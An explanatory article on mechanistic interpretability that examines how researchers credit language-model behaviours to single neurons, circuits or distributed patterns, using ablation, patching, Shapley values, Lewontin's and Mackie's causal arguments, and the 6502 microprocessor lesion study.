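# Context dependence and the attribution of behaviour to single neurons or circuits in neural networks

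## Neurons, circuits and what counts as a behaviour

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing units, or neurons, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Nobody specifies what any one neuron is for, so researchers have to find out by experiment. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by working out what its parts do. A common claim in the field is that a particular neuron produces a particular behaviour. Researchers often support this claim by switching the neuron off. For example, if this changes a language model's answer to a question from "Austin" to "Texas", a researcher might conclude that the neuron produces the answer "Austin", or even that it makes the model name capitals.

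In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They multiplied the activity of one neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, by factors from 0 (off) to 2 (twice its normal value). For most of the questions, some factor in that range changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

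That is a large effect for one neuron, but the same researchers identified it as one of 257 neurons that contribute strongly to the Dallas answer. Whether we can say that neuron 8079 *produces* the capital depends on what it does on other inputs, what the remaining neurons are doing at the time, and how the experimenters intervened on it. To discuss this, we first need to know what a neuron is and what exactly the experimenters changed and measured.

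### A neuron inside a transformer

Llama is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position the model carries along a vector, a long list of numbers, that researchers call the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the work of one layer as a plain sum:

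stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

A layer can only add to the stream, so it removes something by adding the opposite. The attention output comes from attention heads, which carry information between positions, for example from "Dallas" to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and uses it to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

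Neurons sit inside the MLP. For each neuron, the layer computes a single number *a*, the neuron's activation, from the current stream and the neuron's input weights. Each neuron also has an output vector *v*, which stays the same on every prompt after training. The neuron adds *a·v* to the stream, and the whole MLP output is the sum of these terms. For a model with 10 layers of 3,000 neurons, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) counts 30,000 separate additions for every token, only a few of them with a high weight. In Llama's MLPs, *a* can be negative, and the neuron then pushes the stream in the direction opposite to *v*. Arora and colleagues, for example, tie neuron 8079's connection with capitals to its negative activations.

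(In older work on image networks, "neuron" means one unit or one channel of a layer. The logic of the experiments is the same.)

Each token *w* has an output vector, *u(w)*, and its logit measures how well the final stream lines up with that vector. *Sharing Matters* (2024) shows that adding *a·v* to the stream therefore multiplies the token's probability, before the softmax normalises it, by exp(*a* × *v*·*u(w)*). This raises the logits of tokens whose vectors point the same way as *a·v* and lowers those of tokens whose vectors point the other way. So one can rank the vocabulary by *v*·*u(w)* to list the tokens that a neuron promotes. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses such rankings to find output vectors that promote toxic language. The ranking assumes, though, that nothing later in the network responds to what the neuron adds to the stream.

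### Turning a behaviour into a number

"Names capitals" is not yet something an experiment can measure. The usual first step is to name the answer of interest and an alternative, and to take the log-odds between them, which most papers call the logit difference:

log( *p*(Austin) / *p*(Texas) ) = logit(Austin) − logit(Texas)

The total in the softmax cancels, so the two sides are equal. A value of 0 means that both answers are equally probable, and a value of 2 means that "Austin" is about 7.4 times as probable as "Texas". On this scale the neuron's own contribution is *a* × *v*·(*u*(Austin) − *u*(Texas)), up to the final rescaling. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the log-odds more than other measures, mainly because parts of a transformer add to the stream and so add to the log-odds too. They point out that probabilities change less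 consistently, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

Counting changes in the top answer is riskier still. Suppose that a neuron adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "Austin" over "Texas". If "Austin" leads by only 0.3, removing the neuron flips the answer, and the neuron looks decisive. If "Austin" leads by 3, the top answer stays the same, even though the neuron contributes just as much. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a measure with a threshold can make one contributor among many look like the only one that matters, because it happened to push the model past the threshold.

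The log-odds also miss some changes, because they compare only the two named answers. Suppose the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.6, "Texas" 0.2 and "Dallas" 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The model now answers "Dallas", but the log-odds of "Austin" against "Texas" are unchanged, because the odds are still three to one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence detects the change because it compares the whole output distributions. It is the sum over all tokens of *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is a token's original probability and *q* is its probability after the intervention. The sum is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and in this example it is about 0.33. However, KL divergence registers every change, including many that have nothing to do with capitals, and does not show the direction of the changes.

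A single paper can use several of these measures. On a grammar task, Arora and colleagues measure the log-odds of the right verb form against the wrong one (after "The parents", "are" against "is"). On the capitals task, they rank neurons by their contribution to the sum of the five highest logits, then judge neuron 8079 by the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. If "Austin" and "Texas" are both among the top five, the ranking cannot distinguish a neuron that favours "Austin" from one that raises both answers equally, but the probabilities can.

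A behaviour also needs a stated set of prompts. The 50 questions about capitals all have the same form and concern American states, so a result on them is evidence only about those questions. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching experiments support no claims about inputs outside the tested distribution.

### Ways of changing a neuron

To find out what a neuron does, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the neuron's activation with another value and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The methods differ in how they choose that value. Suppose the activation on the Dallas question is 4 (all the numbers in the table are invented).

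| Intervention | What replaces the activation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | Zero | 4 becomes 0 |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a dataset | 4 becomes 0.5 |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another prompt, drawn from a dataset | 4 becomes 1.2, its value on a sentence about cooking |
| Activation patching | Its value on a prompt chosen for a particular contrast | 4 becomes 3.9, its value on the same question about Oakland |
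| Steering | A value that the researcher sets, often a multiple of the original | 4 becomes 8 |

The experiment on neuron 8079 was steering, and with a factor of 0 steering is the same thing as zero ablation.

A neuron's activation may rarely be zero in normal use, in which case setting it to zero to turn the neuron off gives later layers an input unlike any in training. For that reason, Heimersheim and Nanda find replacing the activation with its mean slightly more principled. Resampling uses values that the neuron does take, but adds noise. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and still saw large differences between replacements.

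Patching works like resampling, except that the researcher chooses the other prompt carefully. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the standard procedure as three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher stores the activations. In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the first run, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris".

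Which parts of the model a patch locates depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the parts that represent the prompt's language, while a patch from "The Louvre is in" would locate the parts that deal with the landmark. The Oakland row in the table shows how a patch can miss a relevant neuron. A neuron that makes the model name *some* capital should have nearly the same activation on the Oakland question as on the Dallas one, so swapping the two values would do almost nothing. A researcher who tried only that patch would wrongly conclude that the neuron does not matter. Finding the neuron's effect would require a prompt that asks about Dallas but not for a capital.

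### Direct and total effect

When neuron 8079 changes, the change can reach the output in two ways. The neuron's write *a·v* stays in the stream and enters the final logits. The eight layers after layer 23 also take the altered stream as input, so their outputs may change too.

McGrath and colleagues use two definitions from the theory of causation to distinguish these. The total effect of changing an activation is the difference in the output when everything downstream can change in response. The direct effect is the difference when every other part is held at its value from the original run. If the final rescaling is also held fixed, the direct effect of an ablation is the replacement's contribution to the logits minus the part's original contribution.

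*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a small worked example that uses an attention head instead of a neuron. The head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Removing it should lower the logit by 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2 because later parts of the model change their output and add back 0.3. The direct effect of the removal is −0.5 and the total effect is −0.2. Both numbers are correct, so reporting "the effect" of the head is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies which one.

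How much of a component's effect is direct depends heavily on its position in the network. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because nearly all of the layer's influence passed through later layers. For the very last layers, only the direct effect was sizeable. Ranking neurons by the tokens their output vectors promote, as described above, captures only direct effects, so it will tend to miss what early neurons do.

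### What a neuron responds to and what it does

"This is a capital neuron" can mean that the neuron's activation is large when the text concerns capitals, or that the neuron makes the model say capitals. The first claim is about *a*, and one can check it by recording activations over many texts. The second is about *v* and everything downstream of it, and testing it requires an intervention because recordings alone cannot settle it.

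*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists explaining what causes a component to activate and explaining its downstream effects as separate tasks. The two are easily confused in practice, as with neuron 8079. Its automatic description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". A language model had written 20 candidate descriptions, and this was the one from which a second model could best predict the neuron's activations. The description is therefore only a claim about what activates the neuron. Arora and colleagues then placed the neuron in a group that they named "say a capital", which is a claim about its effect. The steering experiment supports that name, which the description could not have done by itself.

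A neuron can respond reliably to a topic but write into a direction that has no bearing on the answer. It can also have a clear effect on the output even when no description of the text explains its response. For example, McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that lower the score of whichever token the model currently favours. These layers respond to the state of the model's own computation, and the researchers suspect that the layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the input.

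### Three accounts of where the explanation lies

Researchers who agree on all these definitions can still disagree about what size of part deserves the credit for a behaviour.

The unit-level account attributes behaviour to single neurons. On this account, each neuron, or at least each important one, has a role that researchers can state and test on its own. Sharkey and colleagues trace the idea to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which holds that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system.

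On the circuit-level account, a circuit is responsible for the behaviour. A circuit is a small subset of the network's parts and the connections through which they affect each other. A neuron's role is its place in that subset. Arora and colleagues allow both the parts and the connections to differ from one input to the next.

The distributed account explains a behaviour by a pattern of activity across many neurons, often a direction in activation space that does not align with any single neuron. Each neuron takes part in many such patterns, and its activation alone need not represent anything.

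## What it takes to credit a part with a behaviour

Calling a neuron, circuit or pattern "responsible for" a behaviour can mean at least five things. The table lists each as a claim about neuron 8079 and the answer "Austin".

| Criterion | Claim | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Without the neuron, the model no longer answers "Austin" | Ablate the neuron and leave the rest running |
| Sufficiency | With the neuron in place, the model still answers "Austin" after stated other parts are gone | Ablate those other parts and keep the neuron |
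| Size of contribution | The neuron adds a lot to the log-odds of "Austin" over "Texas" | Ablate the neuron and measure the change in log-odds |
| Specificity | The neuron affects the naming of capitals and little else | Ablate the neuron during many other tasks |
| Stability | The neuron's effect stays about the same when the prompt or the other neurons change | Repeat the ablation on varied prompts and with other neurons altered |

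A part can meet one criterion and fail another. The final rescaling of the stream is necessary for the answer "Austin", but it isn't specific, because every other answer requires it too. A neuron that adds 0.01 to the log-odds on every prompt has a stable but negligible effect. A neuron can also contribute a lot without being necessary for the top answer, if "Austin" has a big enough lead.

The steering experiment on neuron 8079 is good evidence of a large effect. It is evidence of necessity only on questions where a factor of 0 changed the answer. It cannot establish sufficiency, because all the other neurons kept working. Its 50 near-identical questions are weak evidence of stability, and showing specificity would require results from tasks unrelated to capitals.

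### Two neurons and three outputs

The criteria lead to different conclusions even in a network with two neurons, A and B. Their activations, *a* and *b*, are each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and both neurons are currently on. Three versions of the network differ only in how they compute the output. One adds the activations, one takes the larger of the two, and one multiplies them.

| | *a* + *b* | max(*a*, *b*) | *a*·*b* |
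| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output with both on | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of removing A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from turning A on while B is off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each neuron | 1 | ½ | ½ |

B is interchangeable with A, so its numbers are the same. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters to the maximum, although removing both takes the output to zero. The researcher also could not tell the sum from the product, since removing either neuron lowers both by 1. To tell them apart, the researcher has to turn A on while B is off, which adds 1 to the sum and nothing to the product.

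Claims about necessity and sufficiency depend on what counts as the behaviour. Suppose it is an output of at least 1. For the product, both neurons are then necessary and neither is sufficient alone. For the maximum or the sum, either neuron is sufficient alone, so neither is necessary. But if we raise the threshold to 2, both neurons become necessary for the sum. The network has not changed, so whether a neuron is necessary depends partly on the threshold the researcher chose.

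The interaction is the cost of removing both neurons minus the two separate costs. For the sum this is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the effects simply add up. For the maximum it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1: each neuron covers for the other, and the damage appears only when both are gone. For the product it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because removing either neuron already does all the damage there is to do. (A researcher who starts with both neurons off and counts gains will get the same numbers with opposite signs, so a reported interaction is hard to read unless the paper gives the direction of the change.)

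### What Shapley values do and do not answer

If we treat the drop in output when we remove a neuron as that neuron's share, the shares don't add up to the whole output. They total 0 for the maximum and 2 for the product, though the output is 1 in both cases. The Shapley value divides the output so that the shares always sum to the total. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players, which here are the neurons.

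The procedure starts with every neuron off and turns them on one at a time, recording how much each one adds to the output at its turn. What a neuron adds can depend on which neurons came before it, so the procedure goes through every possible order and takes the average. For a network of *n* neurons, write *v*(*S*) for the output when only the neurons in the set *S* are on. The Shapley value of A is then a sum over all the sets *S* that leave A out:

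φ(A) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with A) − *v*(*S*) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the neurons in *S* come before A. The second is what A adds to those neurons.

Two neurons can come in only two orders. In the sum, A adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so its value is 1. In the maximum, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, and in the product it does the reverse, so its value averages to ½ in both cases.

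So the maximum and the product get the same half-and-half split, although the neurons are substitutes in the maximum and each is useless without the other in the product. Shapley values must add up to the total and must be equal for interchangeable neurons. Any method that follows those two rules gives A and B half each in both networks. A researcher who removed A and expected to lose ½ would be wrong both times, since the actual loss is 0 for the maximum and 1 for the product.

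Shapley values divide a given total among a given list of parts so that the shares add up to the total and parts that contribute equally get equal shares. They never count the same effect twice, and they give some credit to redundant neurons that single ablations would miss. However, the shares depend on two choices the researcher makes.

A neuron's share of the credit depends on what "off" means and on which parts are included. If the researcher uses mean ablation and the mean activation is 0.5, removing both neurons now lowers the product from 1 to 0.25 and the maximum from 1 to 0.5, so each neuron gets 0.375 in the product and 0.25 in the maximum. If a third neuron, C, is also on and the output is max(*a*, *b*, *c*), A's share falls from ½ to ⅓, even though A does what it did before.

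Shapley values also don't predict what a particular ablation will do, or what the neuron will do on another prompt. They average over many combinations of neurons, most of which may never occur when the model runs normally. Reporting the interaction next to the Shapley values would be enough to distinguish our three networks, but this gets harder with more neurons. The 257 neurons that contribute strongly to the Dallas answer form 32,896 pairs, and a complete table of their on/off combinations would have about 2 × 10⁷⁷ rows. In practice, researchers can only estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders.

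### Lewontin's argument

The geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the whole project of dividing an effect among its causes. Lewontin (1974), in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*, was writing about claims that so much of a human trait comes from genes and so much from the environment. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Genes and environment together produce every individual's traits. They are not rival explanations, of which only one can be right in a given case.
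2. We can measure how much each cause contributed to a single result only if the causes act independently. If two men lay bricks, we can count the bricks that each has laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd.
3. Scientists therefore divide up something else, namely the variation in a population. The analysis of variance splits each individual's deviation from the population mean into a part for the genotype, a part for the environment, a part for their interaction and a random remainder.
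4. These parts are averages over the genotypes and environments that happen to occur in that population. If the mix changes, the parts change, even though every gene works exactly as before.
5. The exception is additivity, where the difference between any two genotypes is the same in every environment.

So where causes interact, a division into shares describes one population at one time, not how the causes work in general. Lewontin thought geneticists should study the norm of reaction, which gives the trait for each combination of genotype and environment. For our two neurons, this is the list of outputs for the four on/off combinations.

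The same argument applies to neurons, with A in place of the genotype and B in place of the environment. Suppose the output is the product of A and B, and that A is on for half the prompts in a dataset and B for 90% of them, independently of each other. The average output is 0.9 when A is on and 0 when it is off, so A accounts for a variance of 0.9² × 0.25 = 0.2025 out of a total of 0.2475, or 82%. B accounts for 9%, and the interaction for the other 9%. If the two frequencies are swapped, B accounts for 82% and A for 9%. Two researchers using these different datasets would therefore disagree about which neuron is important in the same network.

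(Shares of variance would shift between these datasets even for the sum, because a neuron that is nearly always on does not vary much. But turning A on would add exactly 1 to the sum in any dataset, and this is the sense in which additivity is an exception.)

Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation, and that happens here. If A and B are each on half the time, the variance of their product is about 0.19. If B is always on, so that only A varies, the variance rises to 0.25. An experimenter who freezes the rest of a network to study one neuron may therefore find a bigger effect than the neuron usually has.

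Step 2 of the argument seems too strong as Lewontin put it. He wrote that assigning quantities to interacting causes is conceptually impossible, but Shapley values do assign them by a consistent rule, which would give the man with the mortar and the man with the bricks half a wall each. His argument still holds in a weaker form, because the facts about the causes don't settle the shares by themselves. Someone also has to choose a baseline, a list of parts and a way of averaging, and we can't tell from the resulting number whether the two men were substitutes or partners. Three decades later, Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, judged that several of Lewontin's observations were correct and still under-appreciated.

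It also matters how often effects are additive. Lewontin replotted older measurements of how well fruit fly larvae of different genotypes survived at three temperatures. A few genotypes did badly at all three, but most of the curves varied and many crossed, so which genotype did better depended on the temperature. In transformers, direct effects on the logits add up if the final rescaling is held fixed, so one can divide them into shares on a given prompt without running into Lewontin's objection. Total effects, however, are not guaranteed to add up.

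Lewontin's remedy, the complete table of combinations, isn't available for a large network, and even if it were, it would explain little. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as faithful summarisation, so the description has to be short as well as accurate, and a stored simulation of the whole system doesn't qualify. Crediting a behaviour to one neuron is an extreme form of summary, and it is hard to know when it leaves out too much.

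### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

A neuron can be a cause of an answer even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) explains why in *Causes and Conditions*, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or if there had been a sprinkler in the right place.

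On Mackie's analysis, the experts mean that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough for the fire. He called such a part an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. More formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if there are some X and Y such that "A and X, or else Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. In the example, X is the flammable material together with the lack of a sprinkler, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could have started.

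For the Dallas question, A could be neuron 8079 at its usual activation, X the other activity that combines with it to produce "Austin", and Y every other pattern of activity that would produce "Austin". Mackie notes that we can have good evidence for such a claim without being able to list what X and Y contain. This matters for language models because nobody can list them there.

Credit is harder to assign when causes are redundant. Mackie describes a firing squad in which two bullets pass through a man's heart at the same moment. Neither bullet was necessary, and Mackie observes that we would hesitate to say that either one caused his death, although he would have lived if neither had hit him. The maximum of two neurons is similar when both are on, and it seems best to credit the pair.

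Mackie contrasts this with a crime that Smith and Jones commit. If they had refused, their boss would have sent other people to do it. Here his analysis does count Smith and Jones as the cause, because the substitutes never acted. Similarly, a network can contain a backup neuron B that stays inactive until neuron A is removed (one form of self-repair). Removing A then leaves the output unchanged, as with the maximum, but A was producing the output by itself before the removal. Recording whether B was already active in the normal run shows which case applies.

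Mackie also held that a cause is always a cause relative to some background, which he called the causal field. Suppose that a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation. The radiation may explain why he developed it now and not earlier in his life, but it can't explain why he developed it when other people with the same exposure did not. Likewise, with the patch from the Oakland question, a neuron that is equally active on both questions can't explain why the answers differ, though it could still explain why the model names a capital at all.

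### Why some real causes are poor ones to name

It is easy to qualify as an INUS condition. Many of the 257 neurons probably do for the Dallas answer, along with a good deal of the model's general machinery. Woodward (2007), in *Causation in Biology*, observes that philosophers have mostly tried to distinguish causes from non-causes, and sets out instead to explain the distinctions people draw among real causes. Calcott (2017) briefly defines three properties that Woodward set out in 2010: stability is how well a causal relationship holds up across contexts, specificity is how finely the cause controls the effect, and proportionality is whether the descriptions of cause and effect have a matching level of detail.

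*Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* illustrates stability with a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin, who as a result can't read. Genes for dark skin do lead to illiteracy there, but the connection depends entirely on how schools treat people and would disappear if they admitted everyone. Calling these "genes for illiteracy" would be true but badly misleading. A neuron's effect can depend on context in the same way. In the product, A has an effect only when B is on, so if B is off on nearly all prompts, A is a real cause on a handful of them and useless for predicting what the model does on the rest.

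A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what we hear, but the dial is more specific in Calcott's sense because it determines which station plays, while the switch determines only whether there is any sound. A group of neurons can be like the switch if the model can't answer without them but they carry no information about the particular question. People also call a cause specific if it affects one thing and little else, and the table of criteria above uses the word in this sense. The two senses are independent. A neuron might finely control which capital the model names and also disturb its grammar, or it might affect nothing except capitals but control only whether the model names one at all.

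Proportionality bears on whether to credit the neuron, the circuit or the distributed pattern. When the output is the maximum of A and B, "A is on" describes the cause too narrowly, since the output would be the same with only B on. "At least one of A and B is on" matches the effect exactly. When the output is the product of A and B, the matching description is "both are on". A single neuron is not the right thing to name in either case, even though each neuron is part of the cause.

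These properties come in degrees, and a causal claim can be true even if the cause lacks them. A claim about an unstable cause can be accurate if it states the conditions under which it holds. It is misleading to test a neuron on one set of prompts and then name it as if it did the same thing on all prompts.

### The Donkey Kong transistors

We could judge these methods more easily if we tried them on a system whose workings we already know. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand the chip completely, and an earlier project had photographed its circuitry and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough for a simulated chip to run old video games. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip,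 treating three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of an organism.

One of these methods was to damage a single part and see what went wrong. They took each transistor in turn, forced its input high so that it stayed on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
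| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| Only one game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated number of transistors.)

From these results alone, a researcher could conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes them as doing generic work with registers (the chip's small internal stores of numbers) and instruction decoding, which one program uses and another doesn't. Suppose that Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction at startup and the other two games do not. Breaking a transistor that decodes this instruction would stop only Donkey Kong. It would also stop any other program that used the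 instruction, but the experiment included no such program.

Each of the 186 transistors passes the test of necessity for one game. Each also looks specific to that game, but only because the experiment included just two others, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the result would extend to more. The experiment does not measure the size of a transistor's contribution, since it records only whether a game draws its first frame. No single transistor is close to sufficient. As for stability, the simulations covered little more than the start of each game, so a transistor that matters only later would count among the 1,565 with no effect.

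Mackie's causal field gives another way to see what went wrong. The chip runs Donkey Kong now and ran Pitfall earlier because the program in memory changed, while the transistors stayed the same. The transistor is still a cause of Donkey Kong's first frame, since the game would not have started with it stuck on, but it is a background condition, like the flammable material in a fire.

Recording activity instead of damaging parts did not avoid the problem. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They knew from the design that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting that brightness. They suggest that the correlation probably came from differences between stages of the game.

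### Better lesions and better tasks

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, an article on how neuroscientists should study the brain, concludes that interventions on the processor could not explain how it works. That is true of the interventions Jonas and Kording tried, but they say that better ones might have done more. They write that the damage would have been easier to interpret if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step, or if they had controlled exactly which code it was running when the damage occurred. The three commercial games they used are poor tasks for this purpose because each one uses many operations at once.

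A better experiment would use many pairs of short programs that are alike except that one adds two numbers and the other only copies them. If disabling a transistor disrupted every program that adds and none that only copies, the transistor would be a good candidate for part of the adder, because its effect would be specific to addition and stable across programs. The same design works for language models. To credit a neuron with naming capitals, a researcher would want prompts that ask for capitals in many different forms, and closely matched prompts that mention the same places but ask for something else.

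This may also be less of a problem in neural networks than in the chip. The 6502 is built to run any program, so there is no reason for a transistor to be specific to one game. Training adjusts a network's neurons to the tasks in its data, and some of them may well end up specialised. Jonas and Kording likewise consider the parts of a brain much more specialised than those of the processor. Their study shows that finding one behaviour that failed while the others didn't is too weak a test of specific function, because parts with no specific function can pass it. It can't show that neurons lack specific functions.

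Even a well-designed experiment may only establish where something happens. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. She picks out those with faulty video and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. She is right that the computers need the card to display video, and the finding would help anyone repairing one. But she still doesn't know how the card turns numbers into a picture. Jonas and Kording similarly think that damaging the entire graphics chip in their own system might roughly separate the functions but would not amount to understanding.

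Finding the adder would also have required suspecting that it existed, and Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that microprocessors contain them. The pairs of programs described above are easy to design only because we already know what addition is and that the chip performs it. With a language model, researchers have to guess which operations the network has learned before they can write prompts that isolate them. If the guess is wrong, even careful ablations may pick out neurons that have as little to do with capitals as those transistors had with Donkey Kong.

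## How the state of the network changes a neuron's effect

A neuron's output vector *v* is the same for every prompt, much as a transistor in the 6502 performs the same operation whichever game the chip is running. The neuron's effect on the answer can still differ between prompts, because several steps lie between *v* and the answer, and each depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

### Where the effect can change

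The neuron adds *a·v* to the stream, and the activation *a* depends on the input, including distant words. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied first-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at positions where the current word was "the". Gibson estimated from the model's weights that nearby words such as "colour", "Labour" and "BBC" raise the input of neuron 704, while words such as "color", "mom" and "Texas" lower it. The word "the" can therefore activate the neuron differently in British and American texts.

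The next step is the final rescaling. In GPT-2 this is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned multipliers and shifts. Llama uses a variant that skips the subtraction. If we call the divisor *r* and fold the multipliers into the token vectors *u*, the neuron's direct contribution to the log-odds is

*a* × *v*·(*u*(Austin) − *u*(Texas)) / *r*

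If the numerator is 6, the neuron adds 2 to the log-odds when the divisor is 3, but only 1 when the divisor is 6. The same write therefore has half the effect when the stream's norm (its length) doubles, and other parts of the network can double the norm without changing the neuron. Attention and MLP layers also rescale the stream before using it, so a larger norm weakens the neuron's influence on them too.

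How much our neuron changes later neurons also depends on the rest of the stream, because later neurons can switch on or off. Suppose a later neuron's activation is the amount by which its input exceeds 3, or zero if the input is below 3, and our neuron adds 2 to that input. If the rest of the stream supplies 0, the later neuron stays off with or without our neuron. If the rest supplies 2, our neuron raises the later activation from 0 to 1, and if it supplies 5, from 2 to 4. If the later neuron pushes against "Austin", our neuron's total effect can have the opposite sign to its direct effect.

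Finally, the softmax saturates: its output hardly changes once one option is much more likely than the others. Adding 2 to the log-odds of an answer raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.9986. Measuring effects in log-odds avoids this particular problem.

Attention heads contain softmaxes too, and there the problem is harder to avoid. A head scores the earlier positions and uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights, which determine how much information it copies from each position. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and the score for "Dallas" leads by 1. Reducing the lead by 2 lowers the weight on "Dallas" from 0.73 to 0.27. If the lead were 6, the same reduction would lower the weight only from 0.998 to 0.982. The later layers receive very different information in the two cases, so the difference doesn't come from the choice of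 measure.

### Neurons that act through the rescaling

Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing the divisor in layer normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a group of these, called entropy neurons, in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Entropy here means how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy neurons have unusually long output vectors that barely favour any token over another, so they would seem to do nothing if judged by a ranking of the tokens they promote.

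The residual stream in GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no influence on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. This makes the stream's vector longer, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number and the differences between the logits shrink.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated one neuron at a time over a dataset of 25,600 tokens and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. It substantially changed the effect of ablating six entropy neurons, and for some of these only a small fraction of the effect remained. They found similar neurons in other models, including one with 7 billion parameters.

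An entropy neuron does not consistently favour "Austin" or "Texas". Suppose that "Austin" leads by 4 in log-odds and the neuron makes the divisor 25% larger. The lead falls to 3.2, a loss of 0.8 for "Austin". If "Texas" leads by 4, the same change raises the log-odds of "Austin" against "Texas" by 0.8, and if the two are level it has no effect. Stolfo and colleagues found that neurons that lower confidence make the predictions worse when the model is right and better when it is wrong. A researcher who tested only questions that the model answers correctly might wrongly conclude that such a neuron generally works against correct answers.

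The size of the effect also depends on the stream's length. A write of length 4 at right angles to the stream lengthens a stream of length 3 by 67%, to 5, but a stream of length 12 by only about 5%.

### Estimating the effect from the gradient

Measuring the effect of every neuron in the 30,000-neuron model mentioned earlier would take 30,000 runs per prompt. Researchers therefore often use a first-order estimate, which they call attribution patching. If *M* is the measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds, and *g* is its gradient with respect to the activation (how fast *M* changes as *a* starts to change), then

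estimated effect of replacing *a* with *a′* = (*a′* − *a*) × *g*

For zero ablation, *a′* is 0, so the estimate is minus the activation times the gradient. A single backward pass gives the estimates for all components, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains.

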